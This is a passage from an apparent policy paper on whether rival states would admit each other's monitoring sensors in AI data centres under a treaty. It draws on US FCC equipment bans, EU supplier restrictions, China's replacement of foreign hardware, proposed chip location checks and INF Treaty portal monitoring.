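Britain set up its inspection centre to deal with one company. The fourth premise is that governments now distrust foreign equipment in general, not just equipment from named companies. If so, a host might refuse a treaty sensor even if nobody had banned its maker. Among Western governments, the United States has gone furthest, through a list that the FCC maintains.

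### How the Covered List grew

Most electronic products give off radio energy, either on purpose or as a side effect, and need an FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The *Covered List* is the FCC's list of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable security risk, and nothing on it can receive a new authorization. The FCC can add equipment only after Congress or a national security body determines that it is too risky, and the FCC must add it once that determination is made.

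The FCC's list began in March 2021 with the five Chinese companies that Section 889 names. At first it mainly controlled what carriers could buy with federal subsidies, but in November 2022 the FCC stopped authorizing the listed equipment. Manufacturers could still put a Huawei part inside their own products and get those products authorized. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an order adopted in July, describes how the agency closed this gap and how the list meanwhile grew to cover whole classes of foreign equipment.

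| Date | Newly excluded | Deciding factor | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Products containing a listed company's modular transmitter | Who made the transmitter | None for Huawei or ZTE |
| December 2025 | Drones and their critical components | Made abroad | Conditional approval, plus several exemptions |
| March 2026 | Consumer routers | Made abroad | Conditional approval |
| July 2026 | Power inverters and advanced robots | Made abroad | Conditional approval |
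| 13 October 2026 | Products containing a listed company's logic-bearing component | Who made the component | None for Huawei or ZTE |

A modular transmitter is a ready-made radio unit, such as a Wi-Fi module, that manufacturers build into larger products. When FCC (2025) announced that change, it also gave itself the power to act against listed equipment it had authorized before the bans. It used that power in June 2026 to stop further imports from a group of Chinese manufacturers. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants wider bans, pointed out that firms already using the equipment may keep it.

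The drone entry was the first to depend on where a product was made. FCC (2026) applied the same test to inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current for the grid. According to the accompanying security determination, foreign firms could switch inverters off remotely or use them to collect data. Australia had the same fears about Huawei, as did the Commerce Department about Kaspersky. But the inverter entry applies "regardless of the nationality of the producer", so it covers German inverters as well as Chinese ones.

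The jurisdiction argument can't explain that, since few American officials think Berlin would order a manufacturer to sabotage the grid. The determinations also rest on a fear of depending on foreign factories at all. The FCC quotes the President's National Security Strategy, which says the country "must never be dependent on any outside power for core components". This matters for a treaty because one obvious way to reassure a suspicious host is to have a neutral country build the sensors. If Washington listed monitoring equipment as it listed inverters, a Swiss sensor would need special permission too.

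So far, however, the class bans cover only four kinds of product. Most foreign electronics, including most of the electronics in a data center, remain legal to import and sell.

### Permission in exchange for a factory

A company that makes one of the four kinds of product abroad can ask for a conditional approval. The Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security examines the product, and if it tells the FCC that the product poses no unacceptable risk, the FCC exempts the product from the list. Only the Department of War can make this finding for robots.

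Applicants must disclose their foreign owners and investors and describe their supply chain, according to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq. They must also submit a plan for manufacturing in the United States, which Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) describes as a commitment to move production there. By April 2026 the government had approved routers from Netgear, Adtran and Amazon for limited periods, and drones from several smaller companies.

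Moving production to an American plant does not remove a backdoor from a design, which is why Hartcher's Australian official worried more about designers than assemblers. But it does put the production line, staff and records within reach of American inspectors and courts. It also creates American jobs, which probably helps explain the requirement. The approvals show that the government will accept some foreign-designed equipment when it gains more control over manufacturing.

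Huawei and ZTE can't use this route. Their entries contain no exception for conditional approvals.

### One forbidden chip

Under the rule that took effect on 13 October 2026, the FCC will refuse to authorize any manufacturer's device that contains a logic-bearing hardware component from a listed company if it would have refused the same device had the listed company made all of it.

The definition covers any physical component that uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second, which includes practically every modern processor. It excludes passive parts such as resistors, cables, connectors and simple battery cells. The FCC reasoned that a component with logic, unlike a passive part, can accept new firmware, respond to a remote signal or activate dormant code. It added that antivirus software and firewalls are generally not designed to find a backdoor in silicon.

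Industry groups asked the FCC to restrict only components that can route users' traffic or see its contents, the limit Congress had set in Section 889. The FCC refused, as it had for its 2019 subsidy rule. It argued that a compromised chip that never touches user data could still lie dormant for years and then cause power spikes that disrupt communications. David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the FCC that the risks from such components were especially high in data centers.

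In the rule's second week, the FCC blocked two products, a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter, because they contained a chip from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary. Tom's Hardware's *FCC issues first bans under new chip-level rule* describes the chip as a security camera processor with built-in facial recognition. In The Vanguard USA's *FCC blocks two devices over Huawei unit HiSilicon's chip*, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, calls the devices "potential spyware". Neither account mentions a hidden function in the chip. The chip's maker was reason enough to block the devices, as the first premise would predict. A treaty camera built around the same chip would presumably be rejected for the same reason.

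The rule will be hard to enforce because the FCC relies mainly on applicants to certify that their products comply and, according to Legal 500, no complete list of the companies' subsidiaries exists. Huawei's 2023 filing did not mention its subsidiary HiSilicon. The FCC has proposed requiring manufacturers to submit a full list of a product's hardware and software components. Such a list would also help a host examine a treaty sensor.

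### A Chinese power sensor in an American data center

Suppose a Chinese state research institute builds a power sensor for an American AI company's data center. The sensor clamps around a supply cable, digitizes the reading and sends it to a recorder. The institute is not on the Covered List, but the sensor's processor comes from HiSilicon.

The processor is a logic-bearing component, so the FCC would ask whether it would refuse the sensor if Huawei had made the whole device. The Huawei entry covers "telecommunications equipment". A sensor that sends its readings by radio resembles the video transmitter that the FCC has already stopped, but one that stores them on a card for inspectors to collect is harder to call telecommunications equipment. A note to the list restricts categories of equipment to products with certain dangerous capabilities, but the last of these, "otherwise posing an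 unacceptable risk", could describe nearly anything.

Classifying the sensor as test equipment would not exempt it from the Covered List prohibitions. These apply even to equipment that would otherwise need no authorization, according to *Equipment Authorization Procedures* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulations. The rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, normally exempt digital devices used exclusively as industrial or commercial test equipment from most technical requirements, but a permanently installed monitor might not qualify.

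Having the government operate the sensor is more promising. American law lets people import unauthorized equipment for the exclusive use of the US government, and the FCC proposed in July 2026 to keep this exclusion for listed equipment. Federal officials could claim the exclusion if they owned and ran the sensor, but their use might not count as exclusive, because the sensor would exist to inform China. Section 889 might also prevent a federal agency from buying a device containing a Huawei chip.

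Importing samples for examination would be easier. Companies may currently bring in up to 4,000 unauthorized units of a model for testing and product development. The FCC has proposed lowering the limit to 40 for listed equipment, unless its engineering chief approves more. Forty units would be plenty for studying the design, but they could not legally stay in the data center as working sensors.

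If the institute replaces the HiSilicon processor with an American one, the component rule no longer applies. The sensor is also not a drone, a router or a robot. The inverter entry might cause some trouble if read literally, since Mondaq gives the definition as a connected device that converts direct current to alternating current or the reverse, and a sensor that plugs into the mains converts alternating current to direct current for its own use. But the entry is evidently aimed at equipment that feeds the grid. The FCC could therefore probably authorize a power sensor designed by a rival's state laboratory, even though it stopped a dashboard camera over a single chip.

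This odd result arises because the list is based on named companies and kinds of product. The FCC considered a rule closer to the fourth premise, a ban on devices with logic-bearing components from any firm under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction. It declined for the time being because it had little evidence for such a rule and the practical problems were enormous, but it kept the question open. Under that rule, the sensor would still be banned despite its American processor, because the institute would have made the circuit board around it.

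Whether the list covers a sensor can also depend on which institute made it. The list includes the affiliates of each company it names, and a 10% ownership stake is enough to make a company an affiliate. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned conglomerate with many research institutes, is the controlling shareholder of the camera maker Hikvision, so one of its institutes would probably count as Hikvision's affiliate. Hikvision's entry covers only the security uses named in Section 889, so the list would be more likely to cover a camera from that institute than a power meter.

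Even if the FCC authorized a sensor, the Commerce Department could block it, whatever chip it contained, using its powers over foreign technology in supply chains. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, a law firm's briefing, points to these powers, which the department used against Kaspersky.

For the version with the American processor, the two governments might need no new law, only a promise from Washington that Commerce would not intervene. The HiSilicon version is much harder because Huawei's place on the list comes from Section 889, so the FCC could not remove it to help treaty negotiators. Congress could pass an exemption. A treaty that American courts would apply directly, without further legislation, could also override the older statute, but an agreement that the President made alone normally could not. Replacing the HiSilicon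 processor would be far easier than getting an exemption or a treaty.

The institute could also supply only the clamp. The clamp is a coil of wire with no digital logic, so it would fall outside the component rule even if Huawei made it, as long as someone else made the electronics that read it. That could change, since the FCC has asked whether to ban every component from a listed company, and has even mentioned screws and nails.

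### Europe's proposal

The European Union started from a weaker position, because its governments guard their control over national security. In January 2020 they and the European Commission, the EU's executive, agreed on recommendations known as the 5G toolbox. The recommendations were to assess how exposed each supplier was to interference by a foreign state, and to keep high-risk suppliers out of sensitive functions, including the network core, network management and parts of the access network.

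The toolbox was not binding, and many governments did little. In June 2023 the Commission reported that only ten of the 27 member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers. It also declared for the first time that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers. Germany reached its own compromise in 2024. Spain's interior ministry, by contrast, awarded contracts worth about €12 million for storing court-ordered wiretaps on Huawei equipment. Those contracts became public in 2025, and about a month later the Spanish government canceled a separate contract that would have put Huawei equipment into a research network.

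In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would make it compulsory to exclude high-risk suppliers. Mobile operators would have to remove those suppliers' key components within 36 months after the Commission publishes a list of the suppliers. The proposal would also allow restrictions in 18 critical sectors. The technologies at issue include detection and surveillance equipment, cloud computing and semiconductors, so the proposal could apply to almost everything in a monitored data center, including the monitoring equipment.

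Unlike the American class bans, Europe's method would start with the Commission identifying countries that pose a cybersecurity concern. Restrictions would follow a risk assessment requested by the Commission or at least three member states. A Japanese sensor would therefore face little risk of restriction, while a Chinese one might be restricted in every member state at once. This method is closer to the argument from jurisdiction than the American inverter ban is, and it extends that argument well beyond telecoms.

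The proposal needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states to become law. Governments that want to keep control can point to the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state. Huawei objected that excluding suppliers by country of origin, without evidence or technical standards, would violate the EU's principles of fairness and proportionality and its trade obligations. China's Foreign Ministry accused the EU of protectionism, and operators complained mainly about cost.

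### Nuctech's scanners

Europe has already used Chinese sensors in sensitive places. Nuctech, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes X-ray machines that scan luggage, trucks and shipping containers. The state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation controls Nuctech's parent company. The Associated Press reported in January 2022 that Nuctech's equipment was in use at borders, ports and airports in 26 of the 27 EU countries.

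Critics feared that China could use the machines to collect information about cargo and travelers or to disrupt transport. Nuctech replied that the data belonged to its customers. Lithuania blocked a contract for its airports in 2021 on security grounds, but most governments kept buying, often because Nuctech was cheaper. The Commission raided the company's Dutch and Polish offices in April 2024 to look for evidence of unfair state subsidies, and opened an in-depth investigation into the same question in December 2025.

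The United States raised a different objection. In December 2020 the Commerce Department put Nuctech on its Entity List, saying that the company's lower-performing equipment harmed American efforts to stop nuclear smuggling. In other words, the department worried that the scanners would miss things. Under a treaty, the inspecting state would have the same worry, most of all about a sensor supplied by the host.

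Nuctech's record counts against the fourth premise, at least for Europe before 2026. Dozens of European agencies installed measuring instruments at their own borders from a company tied to the Chinese state. But they did so for their own benefit and can unplug a scanner if they become suspicious, whereas a host could not unplug a treaty sensor without breaking the agreement. The scanners also examine other people's cargo, which is much less sensitive than a government's model weights.

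### What removal costs

Operators have long argued that exclusion is unaffordable, but estimates of its cost vary enormously. In 2019 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, estimated that a complete ban on buying Chinese equipment would cost Europe €55 billion and delay 5G by about 18 months. Strand Consult, which favors removing Huawei, calculated in the same year that replacing the Chinese equipment would cost about $3.5 billion. Both had an interest in the answer, and they counted different costs. The GSMA included the higher prices that operators would pay with fewer suppliers competing, while Strand Consult counted only equipment that operators would not soon have replaced anyway.

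Rules published in the Federal Register require US carriers to remove and replace listed equipment if they receive federal subsidies for phone service or accept money from the government's reimbursement program. Congress gave the program $1.9 billion in December 2020. The FCC found that approved claims from small carriers came to $4.98 billion, so it could pay only about 40 percent of the approved amounts. Many carriers could not finish the work, and equipment that the government considered a threat to national security stayed in use. Congress authorized the remaining $3.08 billion in December 2024. The total is roughly five times the FCC's 2019 upper estimate of $960 million for the cost of its subsidy rule, although the two figures do not measure exactly the same thing.

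The FCC has relaxed the class bans, too, because of their cost. Importers may keep selling models that it authorized before it listed their category. The agency has let makers of those drones and routers continue to issue software updates until 2029, because unpatched devices would themselves be dangerous. When parts ran short, it let some router makers change their hardware. On 22 October 2026, the day it announced the first HiSilicon bans, it gave Intel a year to modify foreign-made robotic vehicles already in use in the company's factories.

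Europe will face the same pressure. The 36 months would not begin until the Commission publishes its supplier list, and there has been talk of making the deadline flexible. Britain and Germany both gave their operators more time than their security officials might have liked. But governments have been flexible mainly about equipment already in place, and none of these governments responded to the cost by allowing new purchases for the most sensitive parts of their networks.

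A treaty sensor would always be new equipment, so a state could refuse one without having to replace antennas or compensate rural carriers. The pressure that softened the bans would therefore be missing. A host that refused would give up whatever it expected to gain from the treaty.

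## China's replacement of foreign hardware

The fourth premise has to hold for China too, because a treaty would put American sensors in Chinese data centers as well as Chinese sensors in American ones. China has spent more than a decade removing foreign technology from its government offices, state companies and critical infrastructure. Chinese government purchasing increasingly relies on lists of approved products, while American rules mostly list prohibited ones, so a foreign product that isn't explicitly banned has less chance of being bought in China.

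The Chinese record is harder to check because Beijing publishes some of its rules but often instructs companies privately. Outsiders learn of those instructions from news reports that cite anonymous sources.

### From the Snowden leaks to "Document 79"

The NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 gave Chinese officials a concrete reason to distrust American equipment. In May 2014 the central government's procurement agency excluded Windows 8 from a purchase of computers. That August, state media reported that the agency had dropped Symantec and Kaspersky from its approved antivirus suppliers and kept only Chinese companies. China thus dropped Kaspersky three years before the United States did. Reuters reported in February 2015 that the number of Cisco products on the agency's list had fallen from 60 in 2012 to none by late 2014.

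Around this time officials began to demand "secure and controllable" technology, a phrase they never defined precisely. The banking regulator's rules, from late 2014, were among the most demanding. The regulator wanted 75% of banks' technology to qualify by 2019 and, according to The New York Times, expected suppliers to hand over source code, submit to audits and build in backdoors for officials. American business groups and the US government protested, and the regulator suspended the rules in April 2015.

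Washington gave Beijing another reason for concern in April 2018, when it barred American firms from supplying ZTE because the company had broken the terms of its sanctions settlement. ZTE could not replace its American chips and software, so the ban forced it to halt its main operations within weeks, without any hidden function in those products. Washington let ZTE resume business in July, after it had paid another $1 billion.

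Beijing's orders then became broader. The Financial Times reported in December 2019 that the Communist Party's Central Office had told government offices and public institutions to replace foreign computers and software within three years. In March 2024 The Wall Street Journal described a secret order from September 2022, known as Document 79. It reportedly told state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027 and to report their progress every quarter. Officials showed the order to senior executives but did not let them copy it. The deadline year begins next month. Because the order is secret, outsiders cannot reliably judge how much foreign software remains.

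### Micron and the cybersecurity review

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires operators of critical infrastructure to submit purchases that might affect national security for government review. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs these reviews. Under its rules, reviewers must consider whether someone could use a product to control or damage the infrastructure and whether deliveries might stop for political, diplomatic or trade reasons, so a product with no defects could still fail because of supply risk.

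In March 2023 the regulator opened a review of Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. Seven weeks later it announced that Micron's products had "relatively serious" security problems that endangered the supply chain of critical infrastructure, and it told operators to stop buying them. It published no technical findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers found a flaw or just judged an American supplier unreliable.

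Memory chips hold data while a processor works on it. They have no network connection of their own, so they are hard to use for spying, though a faulty one can crash a server. Many observers saw China's decision on Micron as retaliation. The United States had restricted China's access to chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and added Yangtze Memory, a Chinese competitor of Micron, to its Entity List that December. Reuters reported in October 2025, citing unnamed people, that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centers in China because its business there had not recovered.

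### What a foreign maker must hand over

Beijing publishes lists of permitted products for government computers. In December 2023 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC) released the first results of its "safe and reliable" assessment of processors, operating systems and databases. All 18 approved processors came from Chinese companies, including Huawei and Phytium. Under new purchasing standards, government and Party bodies above the township level had to require products that had passed. The lists included no products from Intel, AMD or Microsoft.

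According to the Financial Times, an applicant must submit its complete research and development documents and its code. The most important criterion is how much of the design, development and production takes place in China, so a foreign maker could disclose everything and still fail. Some of the approved processors use x86, the instruction set that Intel created, which suggests the reviewers care more about who does the engineering than about where an idea came from. Hartcher's Australian official reasoned similarly about Nokia and Huawei.

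No version of Windows was on the 2023 list, even though Microsoft had already made large concessions. It gave CNITSEC access to Windows source code under a 2003 agreement. In 2017 it announced a government edition of Windows 10, made with the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, that let Chinese agencies manage the system's telemetry and updates and use their own encryption. Those controls addressed much of what Washington later objected to in Kaspersky's products.

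Recorded Future, an American security company, reported in 2017 that the testing laboratory CNITSEC belongs to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Specialists in Chinese espionage identify CNITSEC as the public name of the ministry's 13th Bureau, which supports hacking operations. CNITSEC also runs a national database of software vulnerabilities. Recorded Future found that the database had published some serious flaws late, apparently while Chinese hackers were using them, and that someone had later changed the original publication dates of more than 200 entries.

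A foreign company that submits its design to CNITSEC therefore probably shows it to people whose colleagues break into foreign systems. Kaspersky's rule against reviewers with a mandate for offensive hacking would exclude CNITSEC's reviewers, but it would also exclude the British and Australian examiners of Huawei, since Britain's NCSC is part of GCHQ and Australia's ASD used its own hackers. Government staff with the skill to find a hidden function usually work for spy agencies.

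A treaty sensor would put the inspecting state in the same position as those companies. If Washington gave Beijing the full design, the ministry might find a mistake in it before the Americans did. That may be tolerable for a simple power meter, but it would be a serious problem for a network tap.

### Nvidia's chips in Chinese data centers

The American chipmaker Nvidia designed the H20 as a weaker chip that it could sell in China under American export rules. The US government blocked those sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. On 31 July, about two weeks later, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip and submit evidence. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely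 was already mature.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, added a few days later that a built-in "kill switch" would be a gift to hackers. The regulator has published no evidence of a hidden function, and Nvidia cannot easily prove that none exists. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were reportedly in the packaging and sometimes in the servers, so they are not evidence of backdoors in Nvidia's chips, but they showed the Chinese government that the US government was willing to track hardware without telling the buyer.

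Over the following months Beijing discouraged foreign chips more openly. The industry ministry asked Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to explain why they had chosen the H20 over Chinese products, according to Thubron, in *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*. Thubron also cites a November 2025 Reuters report on guidance that new data centers receiving state money use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would consider projects further along case by case. Most Chinese data centers have received some state funding, so the guidance could affect a large share of the sites that a treaty would monitor. But Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, who did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in certain provinces.

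In December 2025 Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. In mid-January 2026 Reuters, citing unnamed people, reported that Chinese customs officials had been telling agents that the H200 could not enter the country. About two weeks later it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for some large technology companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites American licensing records showing approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May, none of which had shipped. Both governments had attached conditions to these sales, so the delay does not by itself show that Beijing kept the chips out. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them.

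Reuters also reported in January that the authorities had told Chinese companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms because it might collect confidential information and send it abroad. The United States had raised the same objection to Kaspersky.

In June 2026 Bloomberg described a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centers. State companies such as China Mobile would operate most of it. The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* reports that at least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers. Nine Chinese AI chips had recently passed a government security review that allows their use in security-sensitive sectors. The final quota may differ from the draft.

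| Date | Measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | State companies to replace foreign software by 2027 (Document 79) | Press report; order secret |
| May 2023 | Critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron | Official announcement, no technical findings |
| December 2023 | Approved processors and operating systems for government | Official lists |
| July 2025 | Nvidia summoned over the H20 | Official announcement, no evidence published |
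| November 2025 | No foreign AI chips in new state-funded data centers | Two unnamed people |
| January 2026 | H200 stopped at customs, then partly allowed | Unnamed people |
| January 2026 | American and Israeli security software to go | Unnamed people |
| June 2026 | 80% Chinese technology in a national network | Press report of a draft |

### Location checks built into exported chips

American proposals to verify the location of exported chips come closest to a real test of how Beijing would treat a foreign verification function. They are meant to catch smuggling, such as when a chip that a Malaysian company bought legally ends up in Shanghai.

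The most discussed method uses the time that a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which answers with a signature made from a secret key that only it holds. If the reply returns after time $t$ and signals travel at speed $v$, the chip's distance $d$ from the server satisfies

$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}.$$

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers a second. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometers away, or 300 if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, so it can't be in China. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the response, but can't make it seem nearer without stealing the chip's key. The check doesn't show what the chip computes, and it needs a network connection, which many proposals for treaty sensors try to avoid.

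The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require protection of this general kind for advanced chips sold abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Accounts of its requirements differ. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, said in a statement published by the Foreign Affairs Committee that the bill would put location verification into practice. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that it would not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown.

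The text of the Chip Security Act helps explain the difference. As quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), it gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", and periodic audits at the customer's site are one of several mechanisms that would qualify. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that a customer who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips first. A signal from the chip avoids this problem, which is also familiar in arms inspection.

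Nvidia may find the signal easier to provide than its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, has suggested. The association had called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm Foster's account.

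The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Lawmakers were trying to attach it to the annual defense bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) had described this as likely. The effort gained support in November after new reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and is under criminal investigation in the United States for suspected smuggling. Megaspeed says it follows export law. On 3 December, the head of an advocacy group that favors tighter rules put the chance of at least a couple of the pending chip measures passing as high as 65% (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

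Nvidia has meanwhile begun to act without a law requiring it to. On 30 November it said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies the identity and location of chips for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software is much weaker than a hidden tracker. It sends Nvidia no data directly and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*.

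The Chip Security Act's location checks would let officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. Exported chips would then be close to the FlexHEG idea, with Washington issuing the licences.

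Beijing's clearest response to location checks is still its summons of Nvidia in July 2025. Congress had not yet passed a law requiring the checks, and Nvidia said it had not built them, but the regulator treated the chips as suspect because of the proposal alone. More recent statements are broader. In November 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, described American export controls in general as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

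The episode suggests that China would reject a verification function that Washington imposed through a product. It is weaker evidence that China would reject verification under a treaty. The location checks serve a policy meant to keep advanced chips away from China, and they would give Beijing no matching view of American data centers. They would also run inside chips that the buyer needs for its work, so the buyer could not remove them if relations broke down. A sensor clamped around a power cable differs in all three respects.

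### Foreign cameras and weather stations

China has also acted on foreign-linked weather stations, which resemble data center sensors more closely than chips do. In October 2023 the Ministry of State Security announced that it had inspected more than 3,000 of them and found hundreds that were illegally sending readings abroad in real time. Some stood near military sites. Officials were worried about temperature, wind and humidity data, some of which anyone could collect with a thermometer. A power reading from an AI data center reveals more, so a host state with this attitude would be unlikely to consider an analog sensor harmless just because it doesn't read files.

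China objected mainly to uncontrolled transmission, though. Chinese law lets foreign organizations take weather measurements with official permission and a Chinese partner. A treaty sensor would meet China's objection better than the weather stations did if the host read its reports before they were sent.

Tesla's cars, which carry several outward-facing cameras, are a more encouraging case. In 2021 Chinese authorities barred them from military compounds and some government sites because they feared the cameras would send images to the United States. Tesla stored its Chinese data in China. In April 2024 China's carmakers' association announced that Teslas built in Shanghai had passed a data security test, which included requirements such as blurring faces outside the car and processing cabin data inside it. Tesla said local authorities had then lifted restrictions on its cars. Beijing thus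 accepted a rival country's cameras in some places that had refused them, once it could set the rules and check compliance. However, a parked car is easier to remove than a sensor installed in a data center, and nothing suggests that Chinese military bases reopened to Teslas.

### Security or industrial policy

If China excludes foreign hardware mainly to help its own manufacturers, the bans are weak evidence of how it would treat a treaty sensor, because a sensor would take no sales from a Chinese company. The bans are much stronger evidence if China excludes the hardware for fear of spying or sabotage.

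Several measures seem to have commercial motives. The approved lists reward production in China, and the June plan sets a quota for domestic suppliers. State media attacked the H20 as outdated and bad for the environment as well as unsafe. The first two complaints would be odd additions if officials had firm evidence of a backdoor. Micron lost its customers soon after its Chinese competitor lost access to American technology.

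Purchases by state-linked buyers support the same conclusion. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese tenders, contracts and other documents and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) that involved restricted Nvidia chips, according to Financial Express' *Over $3 billion in China AI projects linked to restricted Nvidia processors*. The total includes buildings and power systems, and some projects may never receive the chips. Mint's *Nvidia processors power Chinese AI data centre projects worth $3 billion* reports that in July a company in the northwestern province of Gansu awarded a contract for a center with about 3,072 Nvidia processors to a consortium led by a subsidiary of a state-owned builder. It also reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which Washington has blacklisted, bought two H200s in October.

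When reporters asked about the university's purchase, the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning said she did not know the details and criticized American restrictions, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). She did not suggest that the university had taken a security risk. Private companies are even more eager to buy foreign hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than $35 billion worth of a weaker Nvidia card that they can still legally buy, according to two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, cited in The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*.

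The purchases of Nvidia chips by publicly backed centers suggest that Beijing is not convinced the chips contain kill switches, but they do not prove that its security worry is a pretense. Provincial governments want investment and may ignore guidance from the capital, and a university laboratory holds fewer secrets than a ministry. Beijing may also accept some danger because Chinese chips are still weaker and in short supply, just as Britain kept Huawei in its fiber networks when the alternative was dependence on Nokia. Some measures are also hard to explain commercially. The government began with its own offices, and its complaint about American and Israeli security software concerned features that make such software dangerous in any country.

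The fear of being cut off from foreign suppliers, which ZTE's collapse made vivid, gives China a security reason to build an industry that it also wants for profit.

The fourth premise therefore holds for Chinese government systems and critical infrastructure, but only partly for commercial AI data centers, where China has discouraged foreign hardware without eliminating it. IDC, a market research firm, estimated that Nvidia still supplied 34% of AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, but Nvidia says that export controls have effectively shut it out of that market. The two claims cover different things, and smuggling may account for some of the difference.

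The commercial motive would mostly disappear for a treaty sensor. A Chinese company might want the contract to make the meters but would lose little if an American or neutral laboratory made them. The fear of being cut off would still apply to a FlexHEG processor, though not to a clamp. The fear of spying would apply fully, and would be strongest for a tap, because its logs could reveal the design of the Chinese chips as well as the model.

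China also has a reason to refuse that American officials do not share. If the chips in the Reuters documents have arrived, some Chinese data centers contain hardware that Washington barred American companies from selling there. A camera that counted servers or an inspector who read serial numbers would give American investigators evidence of smuggling as well as compliance. Beijing would probably want a promise that inspectors could not use this evidence to enforce export controls, and it might doubt any promise that Congress could later override.

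## When rival states have admitted each other's instruments

The fifth premise is that states will treat foreign equipment the same way under a treaty as they do when buying it. The evidence so far has mostly concerned commercial products. Arms treaties provide a more direct test, because in the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union let each other install measuring equipment next to missile plants and nuclear tests.

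### How a treaty device differs from a purchase

A government that turns down every treaty sensor loses its rival's restraint, which no one else can provide, whereas a phone company that turns down Huawei can buy from Ericsson instead.

Reciprocity also gives the host some protection. A phone company that finds a backdoor in its equipment can only stop buying from the vendor, but if Chinese engineers found a hidden transmitter in an American sensor, Beijing could expel the American inspectors, and Washington would lose its view of China's data centers.

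A treaty can also limit a device to one narrow task and let the host reject it if it can do anything else. The host can examine every unit before installation, at least when there are only a few.

A treaty device is more worrying than a purchase in two ways, however. A vendor usually wants repeat business, whereas an inspecting state installs its sensor to learn things the host might prefer to hide, and its intelligence services would like to learn more. Unlike Nuctech's customers, the host also can't unplug the device at will. A state could therefore be more or less willing to accept a rival's equipment under a treaty than to buy it, and there are historical examples of both.

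### At the gates of Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the longer-range SS-25. A factory at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages and traveled in similar canisters and railcars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the US inspection agency's official history, one telling difference was the second stage, which was 2.87 meters long on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters long on the SS-25.

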